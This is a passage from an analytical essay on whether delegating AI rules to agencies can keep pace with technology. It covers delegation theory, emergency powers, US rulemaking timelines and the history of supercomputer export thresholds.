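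The trouble is that some of the conditions determine how much speed is worth. Suppose an agency can change a rule three years sooner than the legislature. A good change brings a benefit of 10 a year, a bad one does damage of 10 a year, and officials choose correctly with probability *p*. The expected value of acting early is

3 × 10 × (2*p* − 1).

Suppose an agency makes 30 decisions, and its score is the number it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. If officials are right nine times out of ten, the score is 24. If they are right six times out of ten, it falls to 6, and if they are guessing between two equally likely answers, it is expected to be zero. Speed cannot make up for an agency's unreliable tools, because the less reliable the tools are, the less its speed is worth.

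A fast agency can also correct its own mistakes. If it reverses every bad change after one year instead of three, even guessing has an expected value of 10, because half the time the public gains 30 and half the time it loses only 10. But the officials have to notice the mistake first. That requires a goal against which someone can check the results, a condition that broad safety mandates don't meet.

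Failing the conditions about values and political power, by contrast, does not make a quick rule less effective. A supporter of delegation could therefore treat Tucker's list as an ideal and argue for a second-best arrangement. According to the economic idea of the second best, when one requirement of an ideal is out of reach, insisting on all the others may make matters worse. Ideally, elected legislators would make every large choice about AI, but if they cannot do so in time, the alternatives are an official's imperfect decision and a rule that has stopped working.

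Tucker reasons similarly about regulation in general. He writes that one possible benchmark is a detailed code that a legislature passes and courts apply case by case, and that departures from it need a justification. Speed could be part of that justification, but a supporter of delegation would have to show that the legislature cannot act and that delegating will not make it even less likely to act. Legislators who can always delegate when they are stuck have less reason to settle the issue themselves. Tucker thinks Congress already has strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, because politicians know that officials will fill any gap they leave.

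### Delegation without independence

Even read strictly, Tucker's conditions apply only to agencies that are independent of both ministers and the legislature. An office that answers to a minister does not have to meet them, and it can be just as fast. In September 1992, while trying to defend the pound, the British government announced two interest rate increases within a few hours. The government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates only in 1997, for the sake of credibility rather than speed.

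Independence might even make an agency slower. To justify independence, Tucker wants decisions made by a committee whose members have equal votes and serve long, staggered terms. He also wants the agency to publish the principles it will follow, keep rule-writing separate from decisions in individual cases, and release data so that outsiders can check its forecasts. These are sensible protections against the misuse of power, but a minister can sign an order without them.

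Ministers may delay a proposal because a company has lobbied them or an election is near. But a supporter who wants agencies to be independent for that reason would have to show that AI policy has a commitment problem and meets Tucker's other conditions, and the pace of the technology would not help show either.

*New rules?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, comes closer to supporting independence on grounds of adaptability. It examines three regulatory regimes for lessons about AI and concludes that the UK needs independent institutions with enough resources and statutory backing to operate with "appropriate flexibility over the long term". Because this conclusion combines independence with money and legal powers, an agency under a minister might adapt just as well if it had the same money and powers.

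In the United States, Congress probably can no longer make an AI agency fully independent of the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although the 1914 statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the court left room for protection only where an agency "exercises no part of the executive power". Governors of the Federal Reserve are an exception, as World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026) reported. An agency that wrote and enforced rules for AI developers would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress could still delegate to it but could not protect its leaders from dismissal.

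Ministerial control is not necessarily more democratic. Tucker thinks the elected executive is the last body that should control the money supply, because a government that could print money could avoid asking the legislature for taxes. A government that decided which companies could release their models would be similarly tempted to reward its friends and punish its critics. Speed makes this worse, since a minister who can change a rule in a day can quickly misuse that power. Delegation to a minister therefore needs its own limits, which Tucker's seven conditions do not supply.

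### Advice, inaction and temporary powers

Tucker's point about expertise suggests a simpler arrangement, in which experts recommend a new threshold and legislators vote on it. Voters can then hold somebody responsible for the decision. But the recommendation may wait years for parliamentary time. Pace therefore adds to the old argument from expertise, because expert advice doesn't shorten the wait for a vote.

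Elected ministers can also take expert advice, however. A parliament could authorise a minister to change the threshold by order after publishing an expert recommendation. The minister could act within weeks and would have to defend the decision in public. This keeps most of the speed while leaving the decision with someone voters can remove, so the failure of advice to a parliament still does not justify an independent agency.

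Supporters of delegation can also point out that nobody votes for policy drift, so it would be unfair to require democratic approval for the updates it makes necessary.

A legislature's silence is sometimes a decision. Some legislators may have blocked an amendment because they like how drift is changing the law, while others may never have noticed the change. An agency that restored the old coverage would be overruling elected politicians in the first case, when they still had the power to stop the change, and carrying out their original wishes in the second. Officials cannot easily tell which case they face, so legislators should say in the statute whether they want the coverage restored.

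The pacing argument supports interim rules much better than permanent ones. If an agency can write a rule in six months and a legislature would need three years, delegation gives the public the rule two and a half years sooner. After the third year, speed is no longer a reason for the agency to make the decision, because legislators have had time to make it themselves.

Legislators can in principle take back a permanent grant of power too, but its opponents need a majority to end it, and in the United States often more than a majority. A temporary grant lapses unless its supporters find the votes to renew it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) is mainly about whether to give governing roles to AI systems, but it also explains that ordinary delegation works because voters or legislators can monitor the body they have empowered, judge its performance and take the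 power back. Making the grant temporary makes it much easier to take the power back.

It also shows that the arguments from speed and credible commitment call for different kinds of agency. An agency meant to hold politicians to a promise needs long terms and powers that are hard to remove, because companies have little reason to believe the promise will last if the agency's authority may disappear at the next vote. An agency meant to fill a gap while legislators catch up should have short-lived powers that elected politicians can easily withdraw. The two arguments therefore can't be combined to justify a permanent, independent AI regulator.

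### Powers in an emergency

Tucker holds that even in an emergency, when a temporary power seems easiest to defend, an independent agency may not decide for itself that the crisis has enlarged its powers. Only the legislature may extend them, or the elected executive if the legislature has already authorized it to do so.

Under his other rules for a disaster, an agency should try to consult key elected representatives before it uses a legal power in a way that legislators never remotely imagined. When politicians extend an agency's powers, they should make clear whether the agency keeps its independence or must submit each decision for approval. An extension must fit the agency's original purpose and respect any limits that the legislature meant to be absolute. The agency should also plan ahead for unusual measures that it could take with its ordinary powers.

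A law might let an AI agency stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If the agency then found a company using such a model internally, with no plan to release it, Tucker's rules would bar officials from stretching the word "release" to cover internal use. A minister could extend the agency's powers the same day if the statute allowed this in an emergency. Otherwise, the agency would have to go back to the legislature.

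Legislatures can move quickly when enough of their members agree that there is a crisis. In a special session during Franklin Roosevelt's first hundred days in 1933, Congress passed about a dozen important emergency statutes. But those statutes handed power to the executive, and Scheuerman (2000), in *The Economic State of Emergency*, cites the political scientist Clinton Rossiter's judgment that they were the largest single delegation of power in American history.

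An AI emergency might unfold too quickly for even a minister to respond. In that case, the law would need to specify beforehand what officials may do in the first hours, for how long, and who can overrule them. Legislators could do that in an ordinary statute without giving anyone an open-ended power to decide later.

### If technology always accelerates

Emergency powers often outlast the emergencies that prompted them. The political theorist William Scheuerman found that before the twentieth century, governments used these powers mainly in wars and rebellions, and against strikes. Between the world wars, governments began treating economic crises as emergencies too, and they continued to use emergency powers to manage the economy in peacetime. Richard Nixon declared one national emergency over a postal strike in 1970 and another over the balance of payments in 1971. Scheuerman concluded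 that economic emergency powers, which began as a supplement to wartime powers, had become a more or less permanent feature of many democracies.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had welcomed Nazi rule, described this change in a 1950 essay, translated in *Carl Schmitt’s European Jurisprudence* (von Bogdandy, Mehring and Hussain, 2022). He argued that after 1914 European parliaments passed increasingly broad laws that let others legislate for them. He repeated a description of the government decree as "motorised law". When even decrees came to seem slow, officials turned to directives, or "motorised decrees", which they could change overnight and often sent only to the people immediately concerned.

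Schmitt's account of Germany shows how haste can weaken a legal limit. In December 1923 the president issued an emergency tax decree under the constitution because parliament had not passed an enabling law fast enough. At the time this looked like a passing inconvenience, and the next two tax decrees were based on an enabling law. But after July 1930, the president's emergency powers became the usual basis for financial and economic regulation.

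Schmitt had his own reasons to portray parliaments as obsolete. Scheuerman notes that Schmitt was a prominent adviser to the governments that ruled by emergency decree between 1930 and 1933. In 1935 Schmitt praised the Nazis for removing the delay between making a law and applying it, since law was now simply the will of the Führer. Scheuerman objects that Schmitt offered no evidence that Hitler had the wisdom to regulate an economy. Schmitt had assumed that a ruler not tied to old laws would make better ones. Arguments for fast AI rules have nothing to do with Schmitt's politics, but they can make the same mistake if they assume that an up-to-date rule is a good one.

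Scheuerman accepts Schmitt's observation about speed but rejects his conclusion. He thinks the main cause of the speed is capitalism, which rewards companies for producing, selling and innovating faster than their competitors. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, he adds that rapid change favours less democratic ways of adapting a constitution, because public participation takes time. The article opens with the philosopher John Dewey's 1935 complaint that industry changed fastest, politics more slowly, and law slowest of all.

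Dewey's complaint is nearly the same as Marchant's in 2011, and the Donoughmore committee said something similar three years before Dewey. If the gap between technology and law is enough to justify exceptional powers, governments have been entitled to them for at least ninety years. A temporary power that rests on the gap alone would never have a natural end, because some newer technology would have outpaced the law each time the power came up for renewal.

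This does not rule out every delegation. An agency that publishes a proposed threshold, takes comments and stays within a stated purpose acts very differently from an official who issues a private directive. Rates of change also differ, and legislators could tie a power to a measured rate, for example by letting an agency adjust a threshold only while estimates of algorithmic progress stay above a certain level. Those estimates are poor, but using them as a rough test for when the power should end is better than having no test.

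The theory itself also has weaknesses. Scheuerman found emergency economic powers under divided and united parliaments, in rich and poor countries, and under left-wing and right-wing governments. He took this as a sign of a deeper common cause, but it also makes any single cause hard to confirm. Van Kersbergen writes in *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on democracy and speed, that the theory of social acceleration lacks "causal and empirical precision". Emergency rule helped to destroy democracy in Germany, but Britain and the United States used similar powers and remained democracies. Scheuerman's history gives legislators good reason to write an end date into a power and to be suspicious of routine renewals, but it cannot show that any particular delegation will go wrong.

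### What citizens might accept

Slow government may also lose legitimacy. Development and Cooperation's *Time constraints make democracy look dysfunctional* argues that elected governments increasingly look incapable because democratic decisions take time and events move faster. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* warns that if governments try to keep up, a few ruling-party politicians could end up deciding by fiat while parliaments and courts lose influence. Both could be right, since people might dislike both delay and what governments do to avoid it.

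These arguments are about how democracies work. Neither they nor the AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI measures whether citizens would accept rules from experts for the sake of speed.

Researchers could get closer with an experiment that describes the same AI rule to everyone and varies only who made it and how long it took. Some people would read about an independent agency that acted in six months, others about a minister who acted just as quickly, and others about a legislature that took three years. If people accepted the agency's rule and the minister's equally readily, they would be approving of speed, not independence. The researchers should also tell some participants that the rule turned out badly. Tucker holds that legitimacy matters most in such cases, and people who like a fast agency while it succeeds may feel differently once it makes a mistake they cannot punish at an election.

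## How long agencies take to make rules

The third premise of the argument is that agencies can change rules about as fast as AI changes. Supporters seldom give figures for this. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how to word such laws, argues that agencies have an advantage over Congress, partly because opponents can block a bill at more points than a rule. But an agency could be faster than Congress and still take years. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how the US government could lawfully require companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. They warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for a technology that changes so fast.

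Most measurements of how long rulemaking takes come from the United States. Agencies there normally publish a proposed rule and then a final rule in the Federal Register, an official journal, so researchers can measure the time between the two.

### From first draft to last lawsuit

A rule starts when officials decide they may need one, perhaps because a statute orders it or somebody has petitioned for it. They gather evidence, get their managers' approval, and draft the rule with its justification and an analysis of its likely effects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked several agencies how long this takes. According to its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), officials could not say exactly when a rule begins, because staff had sometimes worked on the problem for years before anyone opened a file.

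Much of the time it takes to make a rule passes before the public sees a proposal. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012) cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. On average, the EPA took four years to publish a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule. Pierce, a law professor, blames the courts, which reject a rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or left out data that the agency relied on. Officials therefore have to do nearly all the work before they publish a proposal.

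The evidence an agency needs for a rule can be hard to get. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards for most American workplaces, must show that each standard is feasible in every industry it affects. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) explains that OSHA's researchers can generally visit a workplace only if the employer agrees, and that designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. Officials who wanted to study unreleased AI models would likewise need the developer's agreement unless the statute gave them access.

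The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes the next step, White House review. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews the proposal and later the final rule. Each review should take no more than 90 days. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* puts the typical review at 60 days, with some lasting 120 or longer, and the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker safety rule that was under review for three years. But such cases may not explain much of the usual delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

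The agency then publishes its proposal and invites public comments. It has to consider the comments, and it either changes the rule or explains why it has not. In the 16 cases GAO followed, the time from proposal to final rule ranged from about six months to nearly five years. A final rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule.

A rule may not be final even after an agency issues it. Opponents of an OSHA standard have 60 days to challenge it in court. After courts twice ruled against OSHA's early limits on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, the agency took seven years to issue a permanent limit. Wagner and her colleagues found that the EPA kept changing many of its finished rules for years, as people petitioned it to reconsider or took it to court.

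### The ossification dispute

Thomas McGarity, a law professor, set out the standard complaint about slow rulemaking in a 1992 article on "deossifying" the process. As Yackee and Yackee summarise it in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), he argued that agencies once made rules fairly efficiently, but that from the mid-1970s courts, presidents and Congress each added requirements to impose their own idea of good regulation. Agencies then became so slow, in his account, that they sometimes avoided making rules at all. Scholars who agreed with McGarity mostly relied on the histories of one or a few rules.

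The two GAO reports seem to support his claim. For the 2009 report, auditors randomly selected 16 of the major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years, the EPA five and a half, the Department of Transportation just over three, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) little more than one.

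The SEC's independence may explain its speed, since it was the only one of the four agencies that did not have to submit its rules to the White House. But GAO looked at only four rules from each agency and warned that the sample was not representative. The SEC's rules also dealt with matters such as mutual fund fees, while two of the EPA's concerned drinking water safety. An executive order of February 2025 has since extended White House review to commissions like the SEC.

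For its 2012 report, GAO examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months, and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

Jason and Susan Yackee, who work on law and political science at the University of Wisconsin, reached the opposite conclusion from much larger samples. Their 2010 paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural constraints might speed rules up. But the speeding effect weakened as a proposal aged, and might reverse. The proposals that stay open longest are probably the contested ones, so this exception matters for AI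 rules.

Their 2012 study went back further, to the proposals and final rules that the Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990, including 2,718 final rules. After 1975, the department published over 50% more proposals and final rules a year than it had up to then, although McGarity's argument implied that it would make fewer rules, abandon more proposals and take longer over the rest. It completed nearly 89% of its proposals in the first period and nearly 88% in the second. The evidence of a change was strongest on delay, but the difference was fairly small. The department finished most rules within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two.

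The number of rules an agency made seems to have depended a good deal on what Congress wanted. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output of rules by more than 170%, largely because a 1973 statute required it to protect endangered species. The Bureau of Mines almost stopped making rules after Congress moved most of its duties elsewhere.

Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, extended the argument to state agencies, which matter here because California and other states have drawn up their own frontier AI laws. They surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and concluded that state agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. However, officials may overestimate their own speed, and a survey of whole agencies is weak evidence of how long the hardest rules take.

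### Why the studies disagree

In reply to the 2012 study, Pierce wrote that the Yackees had misunderstood the theory. He admitted that its supporters, himself included, were partly to blame because they had described it too broadly. Most rules are uncontroversial, and agencies make them without much trouble. He thinks the problem affects the roughly 100 rules a year that are "economically significant", which generally means they affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

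Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study of such rules by Public Citizen, an advocacy group. The rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the EPA. When an agency had also asked for comments before drafting its proposal, the average was over four years, though this may only be because agencies ask early about difficult rules, which would take longer anyway. Public Citizen measured from when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda. This leaves out any earlier work, which may be why its average is lower than GAO's.

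| Rules | Before the proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, 1950–1990 (Yackee and Yackee) | Not measured | Mostly under 1 year | Not measured |
| 90 EPA rules (Pierce) | 4 years | 1.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 58 OSHA standards (GAO) | 4.5 years | 3.25 years | 7.75 years |
| 16 significant rules (GAO) | Varied widely | 0.5 to 5 years | Just over 4 years |
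| Economically significant rules (Legal Planet) | Not given | Not given | About 2.5 years |

The Yackees timed only the period after the proposal. Pierce uses the EPA figures to estimate the time before it, and concludes that if most Interior rules took up to two years after the proposal, they took six to eight years in total. This goes too far, because more than half of the Interior rules took less than a year after the proposal, or less than about 3.7 years in total at the same ratio. Also, nobody has shown that Interior's rules needed as much preparation as the EPA's.

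The studies also miss rules that agencies gave up on. The 88% completion rate counts only published proposals, so it leaves out any rule that officials dropped before publication because they expected a fight. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this. GAO's averages also leave out unfinished rules. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997, but those years did not raise the average because OSHA did not issue the standard until 2016.

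Pierce and the Yackees also disagree about when ossification supposedly began. Pierce argues that courts had slowed rulemaking well before 1975 and that the Supreme Court partly freed it in the 1970s, so comparing the years before and after 1975 is uninformative. But the Yackees took their dates from McGarity, the theory's best-known author, and it seems fair to test the theory as he stated it.

Pierce would prefer a comparison with the years before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed what agencies did. His example is a board of steamboat inspectors that Congress created in 1852 to deal with exploding boilers. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it didn't have to follow any other procedures, and no court could overrule it. Within five years it had done everything needed to reduce the explosions. This is a good record, but five years would be a long wait for an AI rule.

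The Yackees' results make it hard to believe that American rulemaking in general has stalled, but Pierce seems right that they do not show that agencies make their most contested rules quickly. He says that no large study has timed economically significant rules from their real beginning, and he calls this a major gap in knowledge.

### Delay as a choice

Rachel Potter, a political scientist, argues in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that officials sometimes hurry a rule through when the president, Congress and the courts look friendly, and slow it down when those institutions look hostile, in the hope that conditions will improve. If she is right, the average times reflect how fast officials wanted to move as well as how fast they could.

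OSHA's ergonomics standard, which dealt with injuries from repetitive or awkward work, fits her account. OSHA spent most of the 1990s preparing it, published a proposal in November 1999, and issued the final standard a year later, just before a new president took office. Officials told GAO that the work had occupied nearly 50 full-time staff in the standards office, where a new standard typically gets about five. Other standards had to wait. Congress overturned the ergonomics standard in 2001.

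Changes of government affect other agencies too. GAO found that since 1948, agencies had made more rules in the last months of every administration that gave way to the other party. Since 1981, incoming administrations had responded by asking agencies to delay and reconsider the new rules. The officials who lead OSHA usually stay for about three years, so an average standard takes longer to make than two of them spend in office. Bullock worries that a sceptical Commerce Secretary might leave AI powers unused, which is therefore an ordinary problem in American rulemaking.

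### Which rules an AI rule would resemble

The first rules imposing duties on frontier developers would almost certainly be among the contested ones. The White House would review them, because Executive Order 12866 treats a rule that raises novel legal or policy issues as significant even if it costs little. The companies are few and rich and have a great deal at stake, and no court would yet have interpreted the statute. Based on the figures above, three to five years seems a reasonable guess for an agency with no deadline, though OSHA's record shows it could take longer.

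Changing a compute threshold might be quicker. If the statute defined the threshold's purpose and the agency already collected the data, officials could perhaps finish within a year of proposing a new number, as Interior usually did. But a dispute over which companies the new number would cover could make the change as slow as any other contested rule.

The fastest of the 58 OSHA standards took 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that current exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce the risk as far as feasible. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards this way again.

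Congress could require less proof from agencies. GAO contrasts OSHA with the EPA, which can set technology-based limits on the hazardous air pollutants listed in the Clean Air Act without first proving that each one is harmful. An AI statute could similarly require officials to keep a threshold in line with a published measure of capability, without having to prove again that models above it are dangerous.

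In the earlier example, officials reviewed a threshold once a year and took six months to change it. If they took two years instead, each threshold would be three years old when its replacement took effect. It would then be 27 times too high if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 216 times too high if they improved sixfold. That is still better than a legislature that acted every four years, whose thresholds would be 81 and 1,296 times too high. But if officials took four years to change it, the threshold would be five years old and 243 times too high even at the lower rate, which is worse than under the legislature.

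### Faster routes

An agency can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It may then issue an interim final rule and ask for comments after the rule takes effect. For a change that nobody is likely to oppose, it can issue a direct final rule. The Food and Drug Administration did this with a rule on ozone-depleting substances, publishing the proposal and the final rule on the same day.

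Agencies often issue rules without proposing them first. From a random sample of 1,338 rules published between 2003 and 2010, GAO estimated that agencies skipped the proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules. These figures cover every reason for skipping it, including general exemptions for areas such as grants and military affairs. Export controls have a separate exemption. An ordinary safety rule for AI developers would probably have to rely on the good cause exception, unless Congress provided another way to skip the proposal.

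When an agency skips advance comment to save time, the public loses its chance to object before the rule takes effect. Companies may already have spent money on complying by the time officials read their objections, and officials who have just issued a rule may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong. Opponents can also challenge the agency's reason for haste in court, and a judge who rejects that reason can throw out the rule without considering whether it was a good one. The pace of AI is a weak reason by itself, because it has been widely known for years and a judge might ask why the agency could not have started sooner.

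OSHA can also issue an emergency standard immediately if workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them. It did so nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of the nine, at least in part. In the last case, OSHA estimated that lower asbestos limits would prevent at least 80 deaths from six months of exposure. The court found this projection from long-term studies too uncertain to justify skipping public comment. OSHA did not try again until 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule that large employers must require vaccination or testing.

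Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are much less certain than estimates of deaths from asbestos, so an AI agency with the same power might fare even worse. The emergency standard also lasts only six months, and OSHA must replace it within that time with a permanent one, which normally takes years to write.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration has a similar power and has used it more easily. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's 2012 report, and nobody challenged them in court. It regulates one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, and judges hold it to a less demanding test. An AI agency with few companies to watch and regular access to their models might be able to act quickly for the same reasons.

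Deadlines are the other common remedy. Congress or the courts had set a timetable for nine of OSHA's 58 standards. Those nine still took 55 months on average, more than four and a half years, compared with about 100 months for the others. Some of the difference probably has other causes. Congress had excused OSHA from parts of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine, and it may have set timetables for hazards that were already well understood. Deadlines can also disrupt an agency's other plans, as court-imposed ones have done at the EPA.

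### Agencies and legislatures on like terms

OSHA took an average of 39 months to get from a published proposal to a final standard. The EU's legislature, which is known for being slow, took about as long, 37 months, to get from a published proposal to final approval of the AI Act.

That comparison makes legislatures look better than they are, because the AI Act passed and most bills do not. Suppose ten new hazards appear. An agency makes rules for five of them after two years and for three more after six, and never deals with the other two. A legislature passes a law on one hazard after a year and does nothing about the other nine. The agency's rules took three and a half years on average and the legislature's law took one, but after six years the agency has dealt with eight hazards and the legislature with one.

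A fairer study would measure from the date when someone with authority first recognised the need for a rule, and record what share of those needs had led to a binding change after each year, counting those that never did. None of the studies above does this for both agencies and legislatures. Researchers could start with the published recommendations of accident investigators, which are dated and often name the body that should act.

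In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that OSHA write a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, an explosion at a sugar refinery killed 14 workers in 2008, and explosions in Tennessee killed five more in 2011. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had not issued a rule. The House passed a bill in 2008 ordering OSHA to write one, but the Senate did not pass it. OSHA dropped the project in 2017.

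In coal mining, by contrast, the agency moved quickly once Congress told it to. In November 1968 an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a new safety law the following year. According to Yackee and Yackee, the Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year, but it proposed 44 in the three years after the law passed.

In cases like this, the agency's time is added to the legislature's. If Congress takes three years to pass an AI law and the agency then takes four to write the rules, developers have no binding duties for seven years. If the law itself contained the duties, they could apply after three. Delegation therefore delays the first rules and saves time only on later revisions, unless legislators also write a starting rule into the law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a similar starting rule,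 a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

An agency's main advantage in making later changes may be that it is more likely than a legislature to act. The Interior Department completed nearly nine in ten of its proposals, while Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. The two rates are not really comparable, since a member can introduce a bill for show and an agency seldom publishes a proposal it does not expect to finish. But a legislature that has passed one AI law may not return to the subject for many years, so an agency that needs three years to change a threshold would still be useful.

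## Technical limits that national agencies were empowered to update

Congress has given federal officials at least two updating powers like those now proposed for AI. One let the president raise the limit on how powerful a computer could be and still be exported without a licence. The other lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily ban a new drug. People looking for examples of fast rulemaking notice these powers because officials used both quickly, so the examples show that an agency can act fast but not that agencies usually do.

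### The supercomputer threshold

US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any machine above a set threshold, because foreign governments could use powerful computers to design weapons or break codes. These controls were a forerunner of today's export rules for AI chips.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the threshold from 1992. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The later figures below apply to civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, India and Russia. Military buyers in that tier had a lower limit until August 2000.

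| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | A new measure replaces MTOPS |

The threshold rose 974-fold over the ten years to 2002, roughly doubling every year, but the increases were uneven. It did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, then was raised five times in two and a half years. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review it every six months.

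A single increase could take effect quickly. President Clinton announced the 85,000 limit on 10 January 2001, and it took effect nine days later. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), the usual requirement to propose a rule first did not apply, because export controls are a military or foreign affairs function. The bureau also classed the rule as "not significant", so the rule did not need White House review.

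These updates kept the law from applying to ordinary office computers. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, so the 1994 threshold would have covered nearly all of them.

### How Congress slowed the changes

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to determine for themselves whether a buyer was military. In 1997, exporters shipped several computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. That November, Congress took back some of the president's discretion in the defence authorisation act for 1998.

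Under a note to 50 U.S.C. § 4604, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a third-tier country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Several senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, then had ten days to insist on a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting, at first for 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold similar machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security.

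The waiting period applied to the notification level but not to the licence threshold. The president could therefore exempt a computer from licensing at once, but companies still had to file a notice for it until the wait ended. The notification level of 28,000 MTOPS that Clinton announced in August 2000 took effect on 26 February 2001, and the 85,000 MTOPS level replaced it 22 days later.

Senator Harry Reid made the pacing argument against this delay in almost the same words people now use about AI. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) quotes him complaining that the system "does not keep pace with the high rate of innovation in the microprocessor market". Computer companies wanted a 30-day wait and settled for 60, according to Baumgartner's *Computer Export Controls* (2005). Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (2000) reported that the Senate approved the shorter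 wait by 86 votes to 11. The change became law that October, almost three years after Congress had set the longer wait.

The 1998 act allowed Congress to delay a new level but not to veto it. Members who wanted to stop an increase had to pass another statute.

### What officials knew

GAO reviewed the reports that presidents sent to Congress and repeatedly found them inadequate. For the August 2000 increase, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. Defense Department officials said they had relied on an existing study because they lacked the resources to do their own. The government had given few answers when asked, for that study, which countries could make good use of such machines.

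The evidence for the 190,000 limit was weaker still. The administration told Congress that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such a server. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that the department could not afford to check such claims with a formal study.

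This mistake may have mattered little. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licences for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved all but one. But licences usually came with conditions on where a computer would be and how the buyer could use it, and exporters who no longer needed a licence didn't have to accept them. Officials were already struggling to enforce the conditions. More than 700 checks on exported machines were outstanding, and in China the government decided when inspectors could visit.

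A more serious problem was that officials were no longer setting the threshold to serve its purpose. In 2001 the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. By then the licence threshold was 85,000 MTOPS. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 limit on the market and on what they believed they could control, not on military uses.

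There is a good argument for controlling only computers that are hard to obtain, because a licence rule achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine from somebody else. But it meant that officials no longer controlled every dangerous computer. An AI agency would face nearly the same choice between covering all models above a fixed level of danger and covering only the newest. For computers, the executive made that choice through a series of technical updates.

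### A new number and a new measure

By May 1999, engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit Clinton announced the following year was 28,000. A buyer could import machines that needed no licence and assemble a system two and a half times as powerful as the limit. The 85,000 limit was above the known clusters again, but it still applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could get past it by connecting more machines.

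Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that clusters could not match a single high-performance machine. The controls may therefore have continued to slow some buyers. But the MTOPS rating was no longer a reliable measure of what a buyer could do, much as training compute has become a poorer guide to AI models that improve by spending longer on an answer.

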